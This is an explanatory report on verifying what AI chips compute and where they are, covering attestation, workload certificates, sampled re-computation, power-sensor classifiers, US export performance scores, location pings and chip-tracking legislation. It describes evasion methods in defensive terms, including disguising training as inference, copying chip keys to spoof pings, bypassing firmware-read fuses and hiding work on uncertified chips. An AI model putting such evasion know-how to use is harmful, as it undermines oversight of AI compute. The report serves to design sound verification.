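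XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that one of NVIDIA's own beta drivers lifted the restriction within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports the mining company NiceHash's claim that miners eventually recovered at least 90% of full speed on every RTX 30 series card.

NVIDIA couldn't leave out the operations that mining uses, because games need them too, so the limiter had to recognise mining. It depended partly on software that NVIDIA or the user could replace. No driver can restore the 64-bit circuits missing from the B300, but their absence affects every program that would have used them. A manufacturer can make a limit hard to remove or make it apply to only one use, but doing both is much harder. The mining case doesn't prove that doing both is impossible, since a limiter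 for AI might be better protected than one for a gaming card, though it would also face attackers with much more to gain.

### What undecidability implies

Any limit on a particular use requires some way to classify programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what a program computes.

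Suppose somebody had a perfect method for deciding whether a program will ever produce a trained language model. For any program Q that doesn't train anything, they could write a new program that runs Q and then trains a language model if Q stops. The new program would produce a model only if Q stops. They could therefore use the method to determine whether Q stops, for any such Q, but Turing proved that no method can do this.

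This rules out a classifier that gives the right answer for every possible program, but not one that works on nearly all the programs people use, or one that sometimes answers "don't know". A regulator could allow only programs in an approved form. This would exclude some harmless programs, but their owners could rewrite them in that form.

The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A real chip has a finite number of possible states, so a method could in principle check them all, but a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 2^640,000,000,000 states, which is far too many to check in practice. A verifier doesn't need to predict every possible run to find out what happened in one 116-day run. With the program, its inputs and enough computing power, the verifier could repeat that run and look at the result.

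What a chip computes depends on its inputs as well as its program. An owner could submit a short program that decrypts instructions from its input and carries them out. The same program would forecast the weather with one input and train a language model with another. An inspector who had only the program couldn't tell which job the chip had done, even if they understood the code perfectly.

To identify a chip's workload, an inspector would need the owner's program and input, along with evidence that the chip ran them. This would be true even if classifying programs were easy, so undecidability is not the reason that chip tests fail to reveal workloads.

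## Extra evidence needed to establish which workloads ran

A chip's operator (the prover) can give the party checking its work (the verifier) a record of the programs it ran and their inputs. The verifier has to establish that the record is both true and complete, since the operator could report most of its work honestly and leave out the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes separate methods for checking declared work and for detecting undeclared work.

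### Attestation

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the code it has loaded. It depends on two cryptographic tools, hashes and key pairs. A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A key pair lets a chip sign a message with a private key. Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

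A typical attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a private key into the chip or has the chip generate one, often while testing or configuring it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program calculates the hash of the firmware before running it. The firmware can then do the same for the next piece of software.
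3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it. Without the random number, the owner could send an old report again.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.

Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware without the manufacturer's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a further protection to stop the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness. The chip stores a version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware that doesn't have a higher one.

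A valid report supports the claim that a genuine chip loaded particular code. It doesn't show what the code was used for, because the same software library, with the same hash, can train a language model or run one.

The claim depends on the key staying secret and the start-up program working correctly. A random manufacturing defect in the signing circuit is fairly harmless, because it would almost always produce an invalid signature, which the verifier would notice. A copied key would be much worse, as would a design bug that let unapproved firmware run without changing the report.

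NVIDIA's H100 supports attestation as part of Confidential Computing, which keeps a program and its data secret even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the most relevant existing system for AI governance because the protected environment is on the accelerator. But it concludes that using such a system to verify workloads for a regulator still requires research and development. Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough.

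### Workload certificates

A chip could also sign a statement about each job it ran, which Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate. A certificate might confirm that the chip trained a model using specific code and data, or that a particular model generated a particular piece of text.

Suppose an operator saves a model's weights every 1,000 training steps. The first certificate could contain the hashes of the program, the training data, the starting weights and the weights after 1,000 steps. The next would start from the hash of those weights, and so on until the end of the run. A verifier could then trace the finished model back to its starting weights, and a missing certificate would leave a gap in the record.

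An unbroken chain for one model doesn't show that the chips trained no others. Ruling that out would require the chips to issue a certificate for everything they ran. Baker and colleagues think permanent secure boot might achieve this by ensuring that the chips always run certificate-issuing firmware and that the operator can't suppress the certificates. The firmware would also need to recognise weights and data in memory even if the operator had disguised them, which they list as an open problem.

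Silent data corruption limits what a certificate can establish. If a chip makes an undetected error during training, it will sign a certificate that has the correct hashes for the program and data but the hash of the wrong weights. The certificate is still good evidence of what the chip ran and which weights it produced, but it doesn't show that a correct run of the program on that data would produce the same weights.

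A hash also reveals nothing about the contents of the file behind it, so the verifier still needs a way to examine the program and data. According to Baker and colleagues, developers released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software in 2023. There isn't yet a version that covers everything a large cluster does and that rival states could trust.

### Logging and sampled re-computation

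A verifier can repeat some of the work and compare the results instead of trusting the chip's signature. Baker and colleagues trace the idea of re-running random segments of training to a 2021 paper and to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper. The prover commits to a record before knowing which parts the verifier will check, so it can't correct only those parts.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this might work between rival states:

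1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The taps calculate hashes of the data and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the data.
3. The prover writes a list of what the servers were doing and which hashes belong to each job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover delivers the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, along with the details needed to repeat the job.
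5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the results. They then check whether the job broke any rules.
6. Only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the sealed area.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but repeating the calculation gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical error.

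Neither side has to trust the other's computers. The proposal uses at least three sets, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the sealed area unless the sets agree. Each party can run the heavy calculation on an ordinary AI accelerator that it doesn't trust. A simple trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised accelerator can't simply return the expected result.

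#### How many records to check

The chance of finding a false record depends on the share of records that are false and on how many the verifier checks. If the share is p, checking n random records has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding at least one:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
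| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The same formula applies to cutting up chips to look for Trojans, but repeating a calculation doesn't destroy anything, so a verifier can check far more records than chips. In the earlier example, 25,000 accelerators perform 10^26 operations in 116 days. If each record covers one second of the whole cluster's work, there are about 10 million records. Checking 3,000 of them means repeating 0.03% of the work, which 250 similar accelerators could do in about three and a half days. A prover who falsified 0.1% of the records, hiding only about 10^23 operations, would have a 95% chance of being caught.

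This calculation assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to construct records that pass a partial re-run without having done the work, so the verifier would need further tests. Sampling also can't find a job that left no record, so Cankaya's design requires guards and sensors to prevent the servers from communicating except through the taps.

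#### How far the designs have come

The taps are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust, but it leaves other methods to determine whether the recorded work was allowed. Cankaya says the design still needs engineering validation and adversarial testing.

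Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred accelerators can serve a model by themselves, so taps need to capture only the text and files going in and out. A large training run would need a single boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed computers. These cryptographic proofs let a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data, but generating them is still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take an A100 less than a second.

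### Why the results must be repeatable

Re-computation works best if an honest prover's result matches the verifier's bit for bit. Computers can produce different results even when they run the same program on the same data, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. The 24-bit adder described earlier lost both ones when it added them to 16,777,216 one at a time, but would have kept them if it had added them together first.

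A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them up in parallel. If the program adds each piece to the total as soon as it is ready, the order can change from run to run, and so can the rounded result. The verifier then has to accept approximate matches, which lets a dishonest prover hide changes that are small enough to count as a match.

Most of the variation in inference is avoidable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models with two standard software packages and got identical results whenever the runs used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size (how many requests the GPU processes together), and division of the model among GPUs. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Switching to different software for that step solved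 the problem in the case Cankaya traced.

Batch size is the only one of these conditions that changes while a model is serving users, so the prover would have to log one extra whole number per forward pass. Two A100s in different cloud companies' data centres gave identical results, although one was a plug-in card and the other a server module. The method depends on this repeatability, and ordinary testing supports it, since good copies of a chip should all give the same answer.

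Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts GPU results on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every bit of a complete forward pass through a four-billion-weight model. The program uses models of matrix arithmetic that Khattak, Mikaitis and other researchers worked out by experiment, so a verifier can check GPU calculations without owning the same GPU. However, the program is too slow to check more than small samples. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one.

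#### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat because thousands of GPUs have to combine their results. Zheng and colleagues found that even a failed network card can change the order of additions, because it makes the communication software reroute data. In one test, repeating a job on 64 GPUs instead of 128 changed the training loss more than a defective GPU did.

ByteDance made its training jobs repeatable so that engineers could find faulty GPUs by comparing results. Its software records or regenerates the same random choices, turns off features that pick a different calculation method from run to run, and fixes the order in which GPUs add and exchange numbers. To repeat part of a job on fewer machines, engineers remove whole copies of the model and leave the division of work within each copy unchanged.

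These measures changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, which would add at most 17 minutes to a 116-day run. They also cut debugging time by 70%, so a company has a reason to adopt them even if no verifier asks. These results come from large production jobs, so they are good evidence that the measures need not slow training much. But ByteDance had to rewrite some of its GPU programs to get these results, and other software may slow down more. Cankaya cites one set of inference programs that lost about 20% of their speed when developers made their results independent of batch size.

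Replays slow down much more when the log is more detailed. ByteDance's replays slowed down by 4.3% when it calculated hashes only at the points where GPUs communicate, and by 684% when it hashed the output of every small GPU program. A verifier would therefore probably have to accept a coarse log and request finer detail only for disputed parts.

### Telling a faulty chip from a false record

Even with perfectly repeatable software, an honest prover's results will sometimes fail to match because a chip made a mistake. Suppose a prover has 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 per million can silently corrupt data, as at Google. That makes 100 faulty chips. At the median rate that Mitra and colleagues measured, 916,000 errors per billion hours, the expected number a day is:

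100 chips × 24 hours × 916,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 2.2

A verifier who checked everything would therefore find about two mismatches a day, or around 250 in 116 days, even if nobody cheated. Treating each one as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement, but ignoring them all would give a cheat an easy excuse.

Sampling makes the problem much smaller. If the verifier checked 0.03% of the work, as in the earlier example, it would have only about a 7% chance of finding at least one honest mismatch in the whole 116 days, so any mismatch it found would deserve a thorough investigation.

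The investigators could start by repeating the disputed calculation on several other machines. If those machines agree with each other but not with the record, the record is wrong, though the cause could still be a fault or a lie. The pattern of mismatches is better evidence of the cause, because honest errors should come repeatedly from the same few chips, while a prover who ran a different program would probably have false records from every chip that took part.

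To check a training run, the verifier should rerun short stretches of it, each starting from weights saved in the log. If a chip made an error on day 10, every later set of weights would differ from those of an error-free run. But each later stretch would still match when rerun from its own saved weights, so a single error would cause only one mismatch.

A suspect chip that repeats the calculation correctly could still have caused the mismatch, because some defective GPUs make errors only rarely, and monitoring can make the errors rarer still. When ByteDance added detailed monitoring, the error rate fell on two GPUs, apparently because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculation.

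The verifier could also limit the number of chips with mismatches. This would make more sense than limiting the total number of mismatches, because errors aren't independent. If they were, and averaged 2.2 a day, ten or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 27 years, but one badly damaged chip could produce hundreds in an hour. The prover might have to take each chip with mismatches out of service, keep it for inspection and repeat the affected work. Mismatches spread over many chips would lead to a wider investigation.

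Cankaya recommends testing the whole system in advance to learn what its usual false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more information, to reliably determine whether an alarm came from a technical error or deliberate cheating. Nobody has yet worked out those steps in detail, partly because the question is political as well as technical.

### Recognising workloads from outside signals

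A verifier can also look for signs of forbidden or undeclared work without seeing any programs or data. Rahman and Tajdari used nine measurements that NVIDIA's GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. They read these once a second without slowing the GPU, and their classifier distinguished training from other work with about 98% accuracy. The main weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the measurements and could report false ones.

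Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a sensor around a GPU's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, and their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the GPU's power draw drops while it updates the weights, since memory speed limits that step.

The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on the other disguises still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the language model, but adding a rule specifically for detecting the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, a considerable drawback even for an operator who escaped detection. However, we can infer little from four disguises about what a well-funded state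 could devise.

Kimpson took a different approach that doesn't require examples of forbidden work. The software learned what the current looked like during permitted work on one H200 and raised an alarm whenever it looked different. In a day of recordings, the software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a verifier with sensors on 100,000 GPUs would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the verifier would need a way to combine results from many GPUs before investigating.

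The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work while the verifier records it. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure. Running some known training as a test exposed some of these failures but not others.

These methods can be used on an untrusted chip, provided its power use or other signals depend consistently on its work. Both power studies used a single H200, and Kimpson's language model had just 168 million weights, so their results may not apply to large models on thousands of GPUs. Even an excellent classifier would only distinguish training from inference, which Baker and colleagues consider too coarse a distinction to verify rules about specific kinds of AI development.

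#### Accounting for all the work

Outside measurements may be more useful for checking that a declaration is complete. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips did and subtracts the declared work. Signs of hidden work include declared jobs that seem to run unusually slowly and chips that use more power than those jobs need.

The difficulty is precision, because an uncertainty of 10% in the 10^26-operation example would leave room for 10^25 hidden operations. Baker and colleagues therefore think this approach suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter much.

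A verifier could also fill a server's unused memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it within a strict time limit. If the operator had used that memory for a hidden model, it would have to fetch the data from somewhere slower. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second, while even a very fast storage drive takes several millionths. An operator might instead keep the data in a neighbouring server's memory, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the test can detect this.

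### A separate verification processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip or small group of chips. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. Both would be inside a sealed enclosure. If anybody tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the private key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its claims, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

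To verify the size of a training run, the processor on each chip might count that chip's operations and send a signed total to the other processors. Together, the processors could confirm that training took fewer than 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number. The owner or a group of states could update the rules that the processors check, and the processors could block any chip with out-of-date firmware.

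In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor replaces the part that connects the accelerator to the network. It can check data entering and leaving the accelerator without relying on the accelerator's own reports. This check would still work if the accelerator had undocumented instructions or even a Trojan, provided the accelerator had no other way to communicate.

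The guarantee processor would still need to be free of design bugs, defects and hidden functions. Checking this should be easier than checking an accelerator, because the processor could be simpler, with a public design and features large enough for inspectors to image.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built these processors into new accelerators, the new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware in frontier AI development. Adding the processors to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could separate the two more easily. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still listed two related measures, tamper-proof enclosures and built-in memory monitors, as proposals.

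Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever both trust the same complex processor, and recommends that researchers give this goal much lower priority. Each side could instead bring its own devices, and the two sides' devices would check each other. Only simple parts, such as the glass fibres that split a signal, would be open to inspection by both.

### On-chip and off-chip verification

Baker and colleagues divide the technical methods into on-chip methods, such as attestation and workload certificates, and off-chip methods, such as network taps and power sensors. On-chip methods can provide the most precise evidence because the chip has direct access to the program and data. But the chip that runs the workload also has to report on it. Making the chip more secure can slow it down or delay its release. A flaw in the circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million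 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Off-chip devices can be designed mainly for security, and some can be added to chips already in use. But they have to infer what is happening inside the chip. Taps can't interpret encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key, and the most thorough ones would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips. Precise monitoring might take one device per accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

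The two approaches also differ in how they handle a cluster where only some chips can issue certificates. Such clusters would be common for years, because operators wouldn't discard all their older accelerators at once. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 accelerators in the earlier example issue perfect certificates and the other 5,000 issue none. Those 5,000 could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 116 days without leaving any record. They could also do part of a larger job and pass the results to the other chips, whose certificates would list the results only as input data.

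A network tap around the whole cluster would capture traffic from both the newer and the older chips, and power sensors would work on either. The verifier could also require the newer chips to exchange data only with other chips that can prove their identity. That would stop the two groups from working together but wouldn't reveal what the older chips were doing, so the verifier would still need to monitor them from outside or confirm they were switched off.

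## What chip testing can and cannot do for AI governance

Rules on AI hardware have different aims, and chip tests help much more with some than with others. An export rule may cover only chips above a certain speed. To stop smuggling, a government needs to identify each chip and know where it is. Other proposals would limit how many chips can work together, or what people may train or run on them.

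The table shows what the factory can confirm, or what a buyer or inspector can confirm with an acceptance test on delivery.

| Aim of the rule | What a test can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Control exports of fast chips | How fast the chip runs in each number format, and how fast it reads memory | That no other firmware or hidden setting would make it faster |
| Stop smuggling | That the chip has its own key, matching its serial number | Where the chip will be next month, or who will use it |
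| Limit cluster size | How many links the chip has and how fast they are | How many chips the owner will connect |
| Restrict training or deployment | That security features block the forbidden actions the tester tried | Which programs the owner will run |

### The US export performance score

Since October 2023, the US Commerce Department has classified AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A multiply-add counts as two operations. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

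NVIDIA's H100 server module has 132 processing blocks switched on. Each can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock step, at 1.83 billion steps a second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 operations a second

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,824

The 8-bit score is the same, because the chip is twice as fast with half as many bits.

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class. Customers could avoid this limit by buying many smaller chips, so the rule also sets a limit based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the most restricted class if its performance density is 5.92 or more. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.44.

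A second, less restricted class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

### Changing a chip's class by switching off blocks

The factory can move a chip into a lower class after testing it. Each working block adds about 120 to the H100's score. Switched-off blocks still count towards the area, so disabling them lowers the density too. The table compares the H100 with two imaginary versions and with the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market using the same die:

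| Chip | TPP | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with 132 blocks on | 15,824 | 19.44 | Most restricted |
| H100 with 40 blocks on | 4,795 | 5.89 | Less restricted |
| H100 with 20 blocks on | 2,398 | 2.95 | Neither |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Neither |

The H20 also shows that the score leaves out memory bandwidth. It can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. It should therefore generate text for a single user about a fifth faster, although its score is only 15% of the H100's. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China.

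A Commerce Department rule from January 2026 sets thresholds for both kinds of speed. It allows case-by-case licences for China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6.5 trillion bytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with the same processor as the H100 and a memory speed of 4.8 trillion bytes a second. The B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is 36,000. The H200 policy still applied in December 2026, although NVIDIA had stopped selling the chip under these licences, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

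Whether a chip stays in its class depends on how the factory disables the blocks. The factory usually blows fuses, tiny links on the chip that can't be restored once blown. If a blown fuse cuts off a block directly, new firmware can't turn the block back on. But if the fuse only stores a setting for firmware to read, an attacker who can replace the firmware may be able to bypass the setting. In 2009, owners of some three-core AMD processors found that a motherboard setting switched on a fourth core.

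An inspector can easily catch a chip that is faster than its label indicates. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns requires 8.8 trillion operations, which take 9 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed and 59 at the H20's. Real programs don't quite reach the peak, but a supposed H20 that finished in 15 milliseconds would clearly be something else. A slow result is weaker evidence that the chip matches its label, because firmware could be slowing down a faster chip. To confirm that the limit is permanent, the inspector would need to read the fuses and check the design to see what they control.

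### Finding out where a chip is

A test can also establish a chip's identity. The tester checks its attestation and records the chip's public key beside the serial number. If the chip later turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, an inspector can trace it to the original sale.

A verifier can time the chip's replies to learn where it is without visiting it. In ping-based location verification, a server in a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds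 by fibre and 17 by radio.

A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. They could, however, copy the chip's key and have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in China, so the method works only if the key stays secret. They could also disconnect the chip. But a chip that doesn't answer might instead be broken, in storage or on an isolated network, so someone would have to check in person.

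The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible. Pings did better than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and better than inventory software and inspections by mail or video.

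CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". But it finds significant shortcomings, including limited precision, which it thinks have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which would usually show which country a chip is in, but not which building. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size.

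CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, could require the best ones. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to use some form of verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that companies export. Regular audits at the customer's site would count, as would location pings, so the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip.

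Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which might give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Sampling works only if the owner can't predict what the inspectors will check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the requirements were feasible. They put nothing in writing, Foster said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

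NVIDIA didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, and Foster has an interest in making the bill seem practical. But NVIDIA announced its own location requirement 18 days after the interview, which makes his account more believable. The association's objection could also be partly right, because a cooperative customer's chips are much easier to locate than those of a smuggler who disconnects them.

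By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other export measures to Congress's annual defence bill. China's government objected, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill.

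*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defense bill text released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips and would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), published the next day, Congress was expected to pass the package within days, but it was not yet law.

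### Fleet Intelligence and the Senate hearing

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software uses communication delays and measurements from the servers to check whether chips are where they should be.

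NVIDIA introduced the software in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Baker and colleagues based their estimate of replacement costs on four million GPUs of one model, the H100, and 100,000 is only 2.5% of that number. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still there.

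NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he believed computers containing NVIDIA chips were reaching China illegally, and that this happened after NVIDIA had sold the chips to computer makers. He also said that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence.

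That is a serious limitation, because the buyers most likely to smuggle chips have the best reason to refuse the software. NVIDIA can require the software when it sells directly to a company, but it has less control over someone who buys a used server from that company.

The hearing didn't settle whether NVIDIA had broken any export rules. Huang maintained that it had complied, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Scott also said in his opening statement that he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

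Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers were using the internet to access advanced American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. No location check can solve this problem, because those chips could pass every ping and inspection. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November. To enforce it, the department needs to know who the cloud company's customers are, which a chip test doesn't reveal.

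### Cluster size and permitted use

A factory can measure a chip's links and permanently disable some of them, but the owner decides how to connect the rest.

A manufacturer could restrict that choice by having each chip accept fast links only from a fixed list of partners, identified by their keys. A tester could then connect an unlisted chip and confirm that the others reject it. The limit wouldn't stop training that works over slower networks.

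For rules on training or deployment, testers can check the enforcement mechanism but not the workload. Suppose each chip needs a current licence to run, as CNAS has proposed. A tester could try an expired licence, a licence for another chip, an old version of the firmware, and a clock set back by a month. The chip should reject them all. If it does, the tester knows that these attacks fail, but a more sophisticated one might still work.

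The tester should also check that valid licences work. If 100,000 chips each checked their licence once a day and one valid check in a million failed, one of the 100,000 chips would stop wrongly about every ten days. Such errors may soon matter more, because Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

### What to do about chips that nobody can fully check

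These mechanisms all assume that the chip has no hidden functions, but inspecting a finished accelerator can't guarantee that. Governments could change how companies make the chips, focus on the most important ones, move the checking to simpler devices, or send people to watch.

#### Jointly supervised production

Inspection at the foundry would provide more assurance than any method of sampling finished chips. Inspectors could compare the masks with a layout they had already reviewed, and one comparison would cover every chip printed from those masks. They could also follow the chips through packaging and seal them for delivery, which would help protect against an attacker who alters a single chip.

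Companies would object to joint production because of trade secrets, and the problem is even bigger for rival states. The United States might have to show China some of the technology it is trying to withhold. The defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act also includes the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

Building a new factory for the purpose would be slow and extremely expensive. TSMC's planned investment in its Arizona sites reached $165 billion in 2025. Supervising an existing factory would cost far less, but neither approach would help with the millions of accelerators already in use.

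#### Stricter assurance for the most critical chips

Companies could instead apply the strictest checks only to chips whose failure would do the most harm, such as those that hold signing keys or control traffic at a cluster's boundary. Destroying 300 security chips at $100 each would cost $30,000, compared with $6 million for 300 accelerators, and smaller dies are quicker to photograph. A company would also have to reveal fewer secrets.

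Reserving the strictest checks for critical chips risks choosing the wrong ones. An attacker can target whichever component gets the weakest checks, which may be an ordinary accelerator. Stricter checks also delay new versions, so the critical chips might be older and slower than the equipment they protect. The approach makes most sense if the checked chips can contain the damage from an unchecked one, for example by controlling its only connection to the outside.

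#### Simpler hardware that inspectors can examine

If inspectors rely on a separate, simpler monitoring device, the accelerator's design can stay secret, and its maker doesn't have to slow it down or redesign it.

But a simple chip may be too slow to analyse all the traffic. An H100 can exchange up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. A monitor that could process one billion bytes a second could check only one byte in 900. It might still control whether a connection is open, or record a small random sample.

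Such a device is also a privacy risk, because it may have access to a company's model weights and its customers' messages. Restricting what the device can send out reduces the risk but makes it harder for the verifier to investigate anything suspicious.

#### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start with today's chips. They can count machines, look for undeclared cables, check seals and run acceptance tests on chips they choose themselves. They can also investigate a chip that has stopped responding to pings. Unannounced visits would make it harder for an owner to hide anything before inspectors arrive.

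Physical inspections take a lot of people, though. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would fill about 12,500 servers. At five minutes per server, one inspector would need 26 working weeks to check them all once. CSET considers pings cheaper than physical inspections and better suited to growing numbers of chips.

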